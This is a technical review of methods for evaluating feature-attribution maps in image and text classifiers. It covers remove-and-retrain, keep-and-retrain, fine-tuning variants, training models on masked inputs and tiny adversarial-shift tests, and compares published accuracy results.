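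The proof assumes that the dataset is balanced, that the feature is either present or absent, and, at first, that only two classes share it. When more classes share it, Cai and colleagues divide them into two groups by the sign of the score and apply the same reasoning. The proof also assumes that removal takes the feature out of every picture of $y^*$ and no picture of $y$, and that it leaves no trace, so nothing leaks through the mask. The feature must be more common than a single class, as stripes are, at 15% against 10%. The proof replaces part of the formula with a first-order Taylor approximation, which is accurate only when the tester removes the feature from a small share of the pictures.

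That last step can fail. Suppose there are three classes of 1,000 pictures each, and a feature appears in 995 pictures of $y^*$ and 10 of $y$. This satisfies the stated conditions, yet removal lowers the information about $y$ from 0.23 bits to 0.005, because the feature had been useful mainly as a sign that a picture did *not* show $y$.

The theorem is easily repaired by assuming that the feature is more common in $y$ than in the rest of the data. Erasing the feature from the rest can then only widen the difference, so the information about $y$ rises without any approximation. Stripes meet this condition, since half of the tigers and 11% of the other pictures have them. Cai and colleagues probably had such cases in mind, because they describe secondary evidence as evidence *for* the class.

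Cai and colleagues also credit an earlier warning about "information swapping". In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg and colleagues developed a fast way to compute Shapley values for models built from decision trees. They left retraining out of their benchmark because it can mislead in some situations, and in the version they later published, they explain that a retrained model can swap its dependence among correlated features. Cai and colleagues present their theorem as a generalisation of this concern from two classes to many. The original remark seems closer to the example of two identical features, where the sign of a score doesn't matter.

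### Negative scores on the object itself

It may seem that a good map should never give negative scores to parts of the object in the picture. Cai and colleagues show that it can, if the map explains the probability of a class rather than its logit. Let $\xi_i^{o_y}$ be the amount that feature $i$ adds to the logit of class $y$. They call the feature a weak positive contributor if

$$1 < \exp\left(\xi_i^{o_y}\right) < \mathbb{E}_{y^*\neq y}\left[\exp\left(\xi_i^{o_{y^*}}\right)\right]$$

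The average on the right runs over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities without the feature. Suppose three classes all have logits of 0, so each has a probability of 33.3%. A feature then adds 1 to the logit of the correct class, 2 to that of another class and nothing to that of the third. The probability of the correct class falls to 24.5%. The feature's score for the final probability is therefore negative, even though the feature raises the logit of the correct class.

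This can't explain the original ROAR results, because the maps that Hooker and colleagues tested explained logits. Secondary evidence doesn't fully fit plain gradients either, since a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients whether or not any other class shares the feature. The practical complaint still holds in both cases, because pixels with large negative values stay in the image. But the reason they are useful to a new network may be unrelated to rival classes.

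### Did the first test of keep and retrain mix two kinds of map?

Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR to KAR because ROAR separated the attribution methods much more widely. Cai and colleagues object that the comparison mixed signed maps with maps that are never negative, such as SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. ROAR removes all the features marked as relevant in a map without negative scores, but leaves the most negative features in place when the map is signed. The wide separation may therefore reflect this difference more than the quality of the maps.

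We can check this against the full results of Hooker and colleagues. For each group of methods, the table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst methods when a tenth of the pixels remained. The signed group consists of the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and the SmoothGrad version of each. The other group consists of the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of the same three methods.

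| Maps compared | Birdsnap, KAR | Birdsnap, ROAR | Food 101, KAR | Food 101, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 17.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 | 74.8 |
| Six signed | 12.5 | 17.3 | 11.9 | 14.0 |
| Six never negative | 8.1 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The objection largely holds. Among signed maps alone, ROAR's range shrinks from 60 or 75 points to 17 or 14, which is not much wider than KAR's. ROAR still has the wider range in every row, but the claim that KAR hardly distinguishes the methods depends mostly on mixing signed and unsigned maps.

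Squaring single maps, which removes the signs, brought the methods only slightly past random order. Much of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad must therefore come from something other than removing the signs, perhaps from the compact areas they select.

### Ranking by size, and fine-tuning

The most direct fix is to ignore the sign and remove the features with the largest absolute scores. Cai and colleagues write this test as |ROAR|. In an example they give, it lowered accuracy to 6% below the level of random removal, whereas removing features by signed score left accuracy above that level.

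Ranking features by absolute value was not new. Squaring a map before ROAR produces the same ranking, and *Explainable AI for Trees* had already used absolute values in some of its frozen-model tests. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* ran ROAR with both signed and absolute rankings, and gave a reason to expect the absolute ranking to do better: the test measures the size of the model's errors, so it should not matter whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. But the curves in that experiment were nearly straight, which left little room for any ranking to do better than the others.

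Ranking features by the size of their scores doesn't solve the problem of redundant features, which may have scores near zero. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top features. They argue that ROAR requires a map to find *all* the features relevant to the task, which no one can expect of a map that describes one trained model. KAR tests only whether the map's top features are useful.

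They then replace retraining with forms of adaptation that take less computation. In keep and fine-tune (KAFT), the tester continues training the original network on the altered images. KAFT-C trains only the last layer, the classification head, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Its counterpart, |RAFT-C|, removes the input features with the largest attribution scores of either sign and also trains only the head.

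| Test | Pixels that remain | Weights that change | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lowest signed scores | All, from a random start | 100% |
| KAR | Highest signed scores | All, from a random start | 100% |
| KAFT | Highest signed scores | All, from the original network | 20% |
| KAFT-C | Highest signed scores | Classification head only | 10% |
| Head-only removal by size | Scores closest to zero | Classification head only | 10% |

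Using fewer training images shortens both the retraining and the computation of attribution maps, because a tester has to compute maps for each one. Cai and colleagues estimate that using a tenth of the images and a tenth of the usual passes through them makes the test 100 times faster than KAR.

### Results with 90% of the pixels removed

The small experiments used a simple convolutional network on MNIST (99.04% clean accuracy), a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 (94.43%) and an EfficientNet on STL10 (80.91%). The table gives the average accuracy over five repetitions.

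| Test and dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better), MNIST | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| ROAR, STL10 | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| KAR (higher is better), MNIST | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| KAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| KAR, STL10 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
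| KAFT-C (higher is better), MNIST | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| KAFT-C, CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| KAFT-C, STL10 | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

In every test that keeps the top pixels, Integrated Gradients comes first, SmoothGrad second and the gradient third. Fine-tuning the whole network gave the same order. On CIFAR-10 under KAR, though, Integrated Gradients leads SmoothGrad by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between repetitions.

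STL10 provides the best evidence that the signs of Integrated Gradients scores mean something. Keeping the top tenth of pixels gives 71.99% accuracy, compared with 60.66% for the bottom tenth and 60.19% for a random tenth. But the same figures count against the sign problem as an explanation of ROAR's results on this dataset. If pixels with large negative scores leaked a lot of information, the bottom tenth should have done clearly better than a random tenth.

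Cai and colleagues suggest in their limitations section reading ROAR and KAR together. A good map's top pixels should be more useful than its bottom ones, as in DiffROAR. By that standard, Integrated Gradients is ahead on CIFAR-10 and STL10, with differences of 4.3 and 11.3 points, while the gradient and SmoothGrad fall slightly below zero. On MNIST the order reverses, with SmoothGrad at 8.0 points, the gradient at 5.5 and Integrated Gradients at 2.0.

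### Is Integrated Gradients supposed to win?

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, because Integrated Gradients has an explicit baseline for absence and SmoothGrad averages out noise. When the tests that keep the top pixels produced this order, Cai and colleagues counted it as evidence for the tests. This is close to the circular reasoning that Wang and Wang criticised. The axioms behind Integrated Gradients specify how its scores add up, but they don't imply that its top tenth of pixels will train the best new network.

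The design also favours methods with a baseline. Cai and colleagues fill removed pixels with the same value that Integrated Gradients uses as its baseline, and they criticise the linear fill and GOAR for separating the two. Their criticism is reasonable, since a map that compares an image with black describes what happens when pixels turn black. But the gradient and SmoothGrad make no such comparison, so the design puts them at a disadvantage. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline but filled removed pixels with the mean colour. When they kept the top tenth of the pixels, SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on Birdsnap (64.64% to 62.64%) and Food 101 (83.30% to 82.35%), and the two were level on ImageNet.

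The home advantage can be large on MNIST. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black background pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network has learned, because those pixels don't differ from the baseline. Only the digit's strokes have nonzero scores. If the tester then removes 90% of the pixels, starting with those whose scores are largest in absolute value, all the strokes are removed and the picture is blank.

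The results suggest that head-only removal by size blanked the digits. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 11.35% in every repetition. That is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network must have been giving the same answer for every picture. A map made by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a random number would blank the digits just as well, so it would be a useful control.

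Keeping the top tenth of the pixels gave 98.99% on MNIST and keeping the bottom tenth gave 97.02%, both far above the 78.62% for a random tenth. Cai and colleagues attribute the 97.02% to evidence in the negative pixels. But with a black baseline, both ends of the ranking consist of pieces of the strokes, while a random tenth is mostly background, which could also explain the gap. The outline of the selected pixels may also reveal the digit, which would raise the score under KAR. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

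### How much of the original network remains

Keeping the top features doesn't by itself answer the objection that retraining changes the model. KAR starts from random weights, like ROAR, while KAFT starts from the original weights but can change all of them. The serious attempt to answer the objection is to freeze everything below the classification head, which Cai and colleagues argue keeps retraining from reorganising unused features.

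Whether it does depends on where the original network discards them. Take the model $f(x) = x_1$ again, with $x_2$ as an exact copy of $x_1$. If the hidden layers drop $x_2$, no new head can recover it. Keeping only $x_2$ then reduces accuracy to chance, so the test correctly rejects a map that ranks $x_2$ first. But if the hidden layers pass on both features and the old head gives $x_2$ a weight of zero, a new head can use $x_2$ instead, and the right and wrong maps tie again. A new head can also use any trace of the mask that the hidden layers pick up.

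Freezing the layers also brings back much of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove. On STL10, with a random 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 60.19% after full retraining, 33.86% after fine-tuning the whole network and 15.30% after training only the head. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with only its head trained reached 12.98% at the same level of random removal, much closer to the 0.5% that Hooker and colleagues measured without retraining than to the 63.53% they measured with it. Even removing a random 10% of the pixels lowered accuracy by 15 points, compared with 4 in their fully retrained networks.

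There seems to be a trade-off, because the more of the original network the tester preserves, the more the gaps left by removed features disrupt its predictions.

### ImageNet and the failure on a transformer

The larger experiments used two pretrained ImageNet networks: a ResNet-50, and Swin-T, a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another through attention. Clean accuracies were 76.13% and 81.47%. Cai and colleagues added three more methods. The gradient multiplied by the input is a one-step version of Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients averages over many baselines, and smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the images along the path. These are the accuracies under KAFT-C:

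| Method | ResNet-50, 10% removed | ResNet-50, 90% removed | Swin-T, 10% removed | Swin-T, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.92 | 12.98 | 72.34 | 8.01 |
| Gradient | 53.80 | 13.06 | 67.78 | 7.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 50.53 | 18.08 | 60.08 | 27.32 |
| Gradient × input | 60.75 | 15.60 | 72.79 | 9.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 63.22 | 24.74 | 73.99 | 9.92 |
| Expected Gradients | 63.02 | 22.10 | 75.23 | 19.38 |
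| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 65.92 | 35.61 | 75.80 | 42.92 |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients scored best on both networks. Part of its lead may come from its smoother maps, since Grabska-Barwińska found that removing features in the order given by a smoother map harms a frozen network's performance less, even when the map belongs to another image.

SmoothGrad's results show that the sign problem also affects lowest-first removal. With 10% of the pixels removed from the ResNet-50's images, SmoothGrad was 10 points worse than random. KAFT-C ranks pixels by signed score, so it first removes those with the most negative scores, to which the network is highly sensitive. Removing the 10% with the largest SmoothGrad scores of either sign gave 48.49%, only 2 points lower than removing the 10% with the lowest signed scores. The paper names a version that keeps the largest scores regardless of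 sign, |KAFT-C|, but reports no results for it.

With 90% of the pixels removed, Integrated Gradients scored 9.92% on Swin-T, close to the 8.01% for random order and far below the 27.32% for SmoothGrad, which it was supposed to beat. Cai and colleagues blame the attribution method rather than the test, citing examples in which Integrated Gradients gave high scores to uninformative parts of the picture. They may well be right, but they had counted success for Integrated Gradients as support for the test, and they did not count this failure as evidence against the test.

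They offer two possible causes. Most of the path from baseline to image may cross a region where the output is saturated, so that the gradients there outweigh the informative ones. The gradient multiplied by the input did about as badly, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the effects of interacting features may cancel. In their example, $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$, Integrated Gradients gives both features zero at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either one would change the output. They say the smoothed version recovers because noise along the path reveals such interactions. But smoothing doesn't help in their own example, because the function's gradient is linear, so the noise averages out and the smoothed scores are also zero.

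### Two equally accurate networks, two verdicts

Other work from 2026 has mostly continued to use the two removal orders. Sarpong and Commey present KAR as the dual of ROAR and require only that a model can still learn from the features a faithful map keeps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports an accuracy of about 30% under ROAR on CIFAR-10 with half of the pixels removed, far below the 79.54% that Cai and colleagues measured for ordinary Integrated Gradients with 90% removed. A better map probably does not explain the whole gap, and different treatment of negative scores is another possible cause.

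Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant new evidence in *Illusion of Explainability*. They don't discuss Cai and colleagues, but they ran KAR in a setting where the mask cannot leak. Their networks identify crops in French fields from a season of satellite images in ten spectral bands, which record different ranges of visible and infrared light. They ranked the bands by Shapley values averaged over the whole test set, and trained new networks on five bands at a time. Every image lost the same bands, so the choice of bands contained no information about the crop in a particular field.

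They trained the original network twice with the same code, settings and random seed. Small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic still led to two different networks, run A and run B, with nearly identical scores of 0.9131 and 0.9137. The score measures how well the predicted area of each crop overlaps the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. New networks trained on all ten bands averaged 0.9106, and those trained on five bands gave these results:

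| Ranking | Top five bands kept | Bottom five bands kept |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, signed values | 0.8893 | 0.9047 |
| Run A, absolute values | 0.9014 | 0.8952 |
| Run B, signed values | 0.9053 | 0.8982 |

The bottom five bands were significantly better than the top five under run A's signed ranking but significantly worse under run B's, even though the two top fives differ by only one band. Ranking run A by absolute values also swapped just one band, and the top five then did better than the bottom five, although that difference was not quite significant.

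Both signed rankings had looked good on the frozen networks. For run A, the average class probability was 0.076 while bands were removed from the top of the ranking, compared with 0.259 in random order, and run B's figures were almost the same. The advantage over random order shrank but remained when Tahiliani and colleagues repeated the frozen test with two other fills, the mean of each band and the same band from another image. A ranking can therefore describe its own network well and still fail KAR, without any leakage through the mask.

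All ten of run A's averaged values were positive, so negative scores in the sense of Cai and colleagues can't be the reason. Redundancy is a more likely reason. Three combinations of the ten bands account for 98.4% of the variation in the data, so most sets of five contain nearly everything a new network needs. Tahiliani and colleagues compared 23 sets, using the same seed for each. Run A's top five came last, but the sets differed from one another only slightly more than repeated training runs did.

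The experiment covers one type of network and one dataset, and it ranks bands for the dataset as a whole rather than pixels for each picture. With 18 kinds of crop instead of seven, the top five bands did slightly better than the bottom five, but the difference was not significant. Tahiliani and colleagues still consider retraining a useful check, but they advise repeating it with rankings from at least two trained networks and with both signed and absolute values.

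## Models prepared for missing features before the test

Remove and retrain (ROAR) makes altered inputs familiar to a network, but the network it tests is no longer the one the map explains. Several research groups avoid this by training the model on incomplete inputs before they compute any maps:

1. Hide random parts of many inputs while training or fine-tuning the model.
2. Compute the attribution maps from the resulting model.
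3. Remove features in the order of each map and test that same model, with no further training.

Training on inputs with random gaps addresses both complaints, because the model has seen incomplete inputs and the same model is explained and tested. Cai and colleagues fine-tune after a map has been used to choose the pixels. Here, training ends before any map is made, so one model can be used to test every attribution method. Random gaps are also unrelated to the label, so training doesn't reward predicting the class from the shape of a gap.

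The conclusions apply only to the prepared model. Take the model $f(x) = x_1$ again, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. If training hides each feature at random, the model must sometimes predict without $x_1$, and it may become $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. A correct map now gives both features the same score, and removing either one leaves accuracy at 100%. These results are true of the new model, but they don't reveal that the old one ignored $x_2$. A lender that deploys the prepared model can rely on them, but an auditor can't use them to assess an unprepared model that is already in use.

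### Inputs the model never learned to handle

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*, give an unusual reason for preparing a model for missing features. They find the standard objection about distribution shift too weak. They argue that if a tester replaces some words and a trained model's output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change, and that asking what the output would have been if the model had been trained on such text means asking about a different model.

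Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and it may not. Suppose that BERT, a language model, learns to rate the sentiment of single words, and the tester removes a word by substituting the token that BERT uses for hidden words. Every score then depends on the output for that token, which no training example covered. The random starting weights and the designer's settings largely determine that output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. The scores may still describe the model accurately, since it does respond to the token in that way, but they measure something few readers meant to ask about.

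Preparing the model made a large difference in one of their experiments on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They sampled random sets of words and kept whichever set best sustained the model's confidence. With ordinary BERT models, confidence was on average 1.5 points higher on the best sets than on the full text, while with prepared models it was 15.4 points lower. An ordinary model can apparently be very confident when given only fragments of the text, which makes good scores easy to find.

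In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues describe this problem in photographs and call it missingness bias. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet pictures and gave the results to a ResNet-50. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, which resemble the black squares more than the original picture. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original class.

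Jain and colleagues removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient. The ResNet's predictions changed rapidly even when the least salient patches went first. They used this order to expose the bias, not to compare attribution methods, and they ranked the patches with one simple saliency map.

A vision transformer can work without fill values. It cuts the image into patches and converts each into a token that records its position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can delete those of the removed patches. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept its original prediction, or moved to a related class, even when large parts of the image were missing. Blacking out the patches harmed the transformer more than deleting them did, but less than blacking them out harmed the ResNet.

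### Recipes and their costs

Jain and colleagues also trained both networks with a random half of the patches missing. The ResNet became much steadier, while the transformer hardly changed. Jain and colleagues describe this as an adaptation of ROAR, but ROAR removes pixels that a map has chosen, so their experiment belongs with the methods that prepare a model for missing features before the test.

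Preparing the ResNet for missing patches also made it useful for testing maps. The test compared four maps from LIME, a method that switches parts of an input off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs. One map explained the network under test, one explained a copy trained from another random start, one explained a network of the other type, and one was random. Removing the highest-scored patches changed the ordinary ResNet's predictions at about the same rate with all four maps. The network's own map did best with both the prepared ResNet and the ordinary transformer.

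Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every example to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words left. In ordinary models, accuracy differed between five ways of removing words, sometimes by 10 points or more. Training on the masked copies improved accuracy on incomplete text by as much as 22.9 points and almost erased these differences, so it seems to matter more than how the words are removed.

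Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, prepare image networks by setting scattered pixels and small squares to zero in half of the training batches. They later use the same fill in the test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They leave half of each batch intact and hide a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all.

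*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) departs from the basic procedure by computing the maps from the original network but running the removal test on a copy fine-tuned with up to 10% of the input hidden.

| Preparation | Share hidden in training | Accuracy on intact inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, six text datasets | 50% to 95% | 0.7 points lower on average |
| Brocki and Chung, ImageNet | Up to 30% as single pixels, plus squares | 76.2% before, 74.7% after |
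| Brocki and Chung, Food101 | Up to 30% as single pixels, plus squares | 83.5% before, 81.5% after |
| Madsen and colleagues, 16 text datasets | 0% to 100% | No overall loss |
| Zheng and colleagues, ResNet on CIFAR-100 | Up to 10% | 73.2% before, 73.1% after |

The drawbacks are small, but sometimes larger than this. The accuracy of a vision transformer that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 fell from 50.3% to 46.9%. Madsen and colleagues needed up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to learn two artificial reasoning tasks properly.

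A fine-tuned copy can match the original network's accuracy and still work differently. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the copy gave the same answer as the original. The more they hid during fine-tuning, the better the copy handled images with gaps, but the less it agreed with the original on them. They chose 10% as a compromise. Some disagreement is intended, since the original handles gaps badly, but their figures can't separate this from a change in what the network relies on. The objection to retraining therefore still applies, because the maps explain the original but the test is run on the copy. It is weaker here because the copy starts from the original weights and no map influences its training.

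Preparation suits models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learned a token for hidden words during pretraining. Large language models that predict the next word usually have no such token. Madsen and colleagues leave them to future work and suggest either hiding random words in the input while keeping the next-word objective, or explaining in the prompt that a placeholder stands for redacted text. The second option would need its own check, since the model may not treat the placeholder as missing information even when told to. Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to next-word models in 2021 to find the few words that matter most.

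### Random gaps and the gaps a map makes

Removing features according to an attribution map may take out a whole face or every adjective, and a model that is used to random gaps may not be used to these. Brocki and Chung concede that their training probably protects a network only against random changes, and they suggest adding adversarial training.

Madsen and colleagues tested the assumption. They recorded the values inside RoBERTa for randomly masked validation texts, then checked how unusual the values were for texts masked according to a map. They used a statistical test to combine the results into one probability for the whole test set. With prepared models, the texts masked according to a map almost never counted as unusual at the usual 5% threshold. The exceptions included one of the reasoning tasks when every word was hidden, which is rare during preparation because the hidden share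 varies evenly from 0% to 100%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the masked texts often counted as unusual. Madsen and colleagues note that passing such a test cannot prove that the inputs are familiar.

Zheng and colleagues' method, F-Fidelity, instead limits how much of the input is removed at once. Suppose the tester wants to examine the top 300 of an input's 1,000 features. An ordinary test removes all 300. F-Fidelity removes a random 100 of them, or 10% of the input, and averages the results over 50 such draws. For the lowest-first version, it removes a random 100 of the bottom 700.

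The limit has a drawback when evidence is redundant. If 200 pixels all show the same stripe, removing 100 of them may change nothing, even if the stripe is important. The draws also don't depend on the ranking within the top 300, so the tester has to repeat the test with groups of different sizes, which ranged from 5% to 95% of the input in these experiments.

### Whether the order still matters

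Zheng and colleagues tested their method on maps with a known ranking. They took a map, mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, and assumed that each noisier version was worse. They then compared the ranking from each removal test with this order. In the table, the signs are arranged so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse. Partial removal, an earlier test by some of the same researchers, removes a random part of the selected features but keeps the original network.

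| Highest-first test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Partial removal, original network | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Lowest-first removal scored 1.00 in all sixteen cases, even with an unprepared network, so preparation mattered only for highest-first removal. Much of the improvement in highest-first scores came from removing fewer features, since partial removal without fine-tuning already had a perfect score in three of the four columns. The order still affected F-Fidelity with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where highest-first removal scored only 0.60.

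This is some of the best evidence for removing the least important features first, but the design favours that order. Noise makes a map both less accurate and more scattered, and scattered holes alone worsen a lowest-first score on a frozen network. The test could therefore rank the maps correctly just by how scattered they are. Scatter can't easily explain the perfect lowest-first results with retrained networks, though, because those networks cope well with scattered holes.

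Other kinds of data don't show the same advantage. With a recurrent network on Boiler, a dataset of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults, every test recovered the ranking almost perfectly under highest-first removal. Lowest-first removal reached 0.22 with the original network, 0.36 with retraining and 0.86 with F-Fidelity. On film reviews, both orders already recovered the ranking perfectly with an ordinary recurrent network. Hiding 10% of the words lowered that network's accuracy by less than 3 points, whereas hiding 10% of the pixels lowered the CIFAR-100 ResNet's by 31. Zheng and colleagues reasonably conclude that a tester should measure this drop first and use the simpler test if it is small.

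Ranking damaged copies of one map is easier than ranking different methods. In the only comparison of different methods, F-Fidelity ranked Grad-CAM above the plain gradient in both removal orders, on Tiny ImageNet and on a sample of ImageNet.

Hase and colleagues also tested explanations both by keeping the top words and by removing them. LIME beat Integrated Gradients in both tests on all five datasets in their main comparison, with and without preparation. But on prepared models, random search beat LIME on four of the five datasets when the top words were kept, while LIME beat random search on four when they were removed. Random search chooses a separate set of words for each test, however, so it doesn't produce a single ranking that could be used for both.

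Brocki and Chung ran both orders but ranked methods only by the area between the two curves. These are their results on Food101, where a larger area is better:

| Map | Ordinary training | Prepared network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
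| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Preparing the network changed the ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared came first and signed Integrated Gradients was near the bottom with the ordinary network, but all three signed maps were far ahead with the prepared one. The lowest-first curves help explain why. When the tester removed the pixels with the most negative scores, the prepared network's logit rose, as it should if those pixels counted against the class. The ordinary network's logit fell at once, probably because damage from the gaps outweighed the benefit of removing those pixels.

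The measure favours signed maps, because the area is largest when evidence for the class is removed first in one order and evidence against it is removed first in the other. Multiplying by the input also helps when removed features are set to zero. But both advantages existed before the preparation, so they don't explain the jump. Brocki and Chung suggest that the rapid changes of sign in such maps, which researchers often dismiss as noise, may describe the network correctly. Their result supports this for prepared networks, but ordinary networks may differ, since preparation can change the gradients as well as the response to missing features.

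The results of Madsen and colleagues are less uniform. Their main experiments mask the highest-scored words first and recompute the map after each step, so they don't show whether the order of masking matters. They score a map by the area between its curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area for a map that immediately reduced the model to its fully masked performance. On film reviews, signed Integrated Gradients scored 105.6% and the absolute version 45.3%. A signed map can exceed 100% because masking certain words makes the model give the wrong answer. But with the gradient multiplied by the input, the signed version scored −12.2%, worse than random, and the absolute version 23.5%.

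The best score in that experiment, 187.3%, came from a search for the most damaging order in which to remove words. The search optimises the test score directly, so its lead was almost guaranteed. Preparing the model makes such a search more meaningful, because the model has at least learned to handle the missing words that the search exploits.

### Tiny changes instead of gaps

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, leave the network as it is and give up removal. They shift every colour value by a single level out of 255, in whichever direction makes the network's error larger:

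$$\delta = \frac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of the error, and sgn keeps only the sign. Such an adversarial change is invisible to a person but often changes the prediction. The tester then restores the original pixels from the highest score down, and with a good map the class probability recovers quickly. Reading the curve backwards shows the effect of altering the lowest-scored pixels first, so this is a counterpart of lowest-first removal that uses a tiny shift instead of a fill. Nieradzik and colleagues report no results for the opposite order.

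They compared 14 attribution methods and two controls, random scores and an edge detector, on 15 combinations of network and dataset. Their test ranked random scores last and the edge detector second to last on all 15. The deletion test ranked random scores last on two combinations and the edge detector second to last on three, while insertion into a blurred image produced each result on 12. Rankings from different combinations also agreed slightly more under their test than under blurred insertion, at 0.47 against 0.43 on a scale where 1 means the same order.

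SmoothGrad came first on average and the plain gradient second. With blurred insertion, the plain gradient had been the worst of the 14. The design largely accounts for this. For such a small change, the loss rises by approximately

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \frac{1}{255}\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Restoring pixel $i$ removes its term from the sum, so it is best to restore pixels in order of gradient size. A gradient map ranks them in nearly that order by construction. The test therefore measures sensitivity to small changes rather than how much evidence each pixel provides.

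Nieradzik and colleagues argue that a shift of one level keeps the image close to the training data. The colours do hardly change, but the tester chose the pattern of shifts to mislead the network, and ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain it. Repeating the experiments with a stronger attack gave the same ranking of methods, although that attack also follows the gradient.
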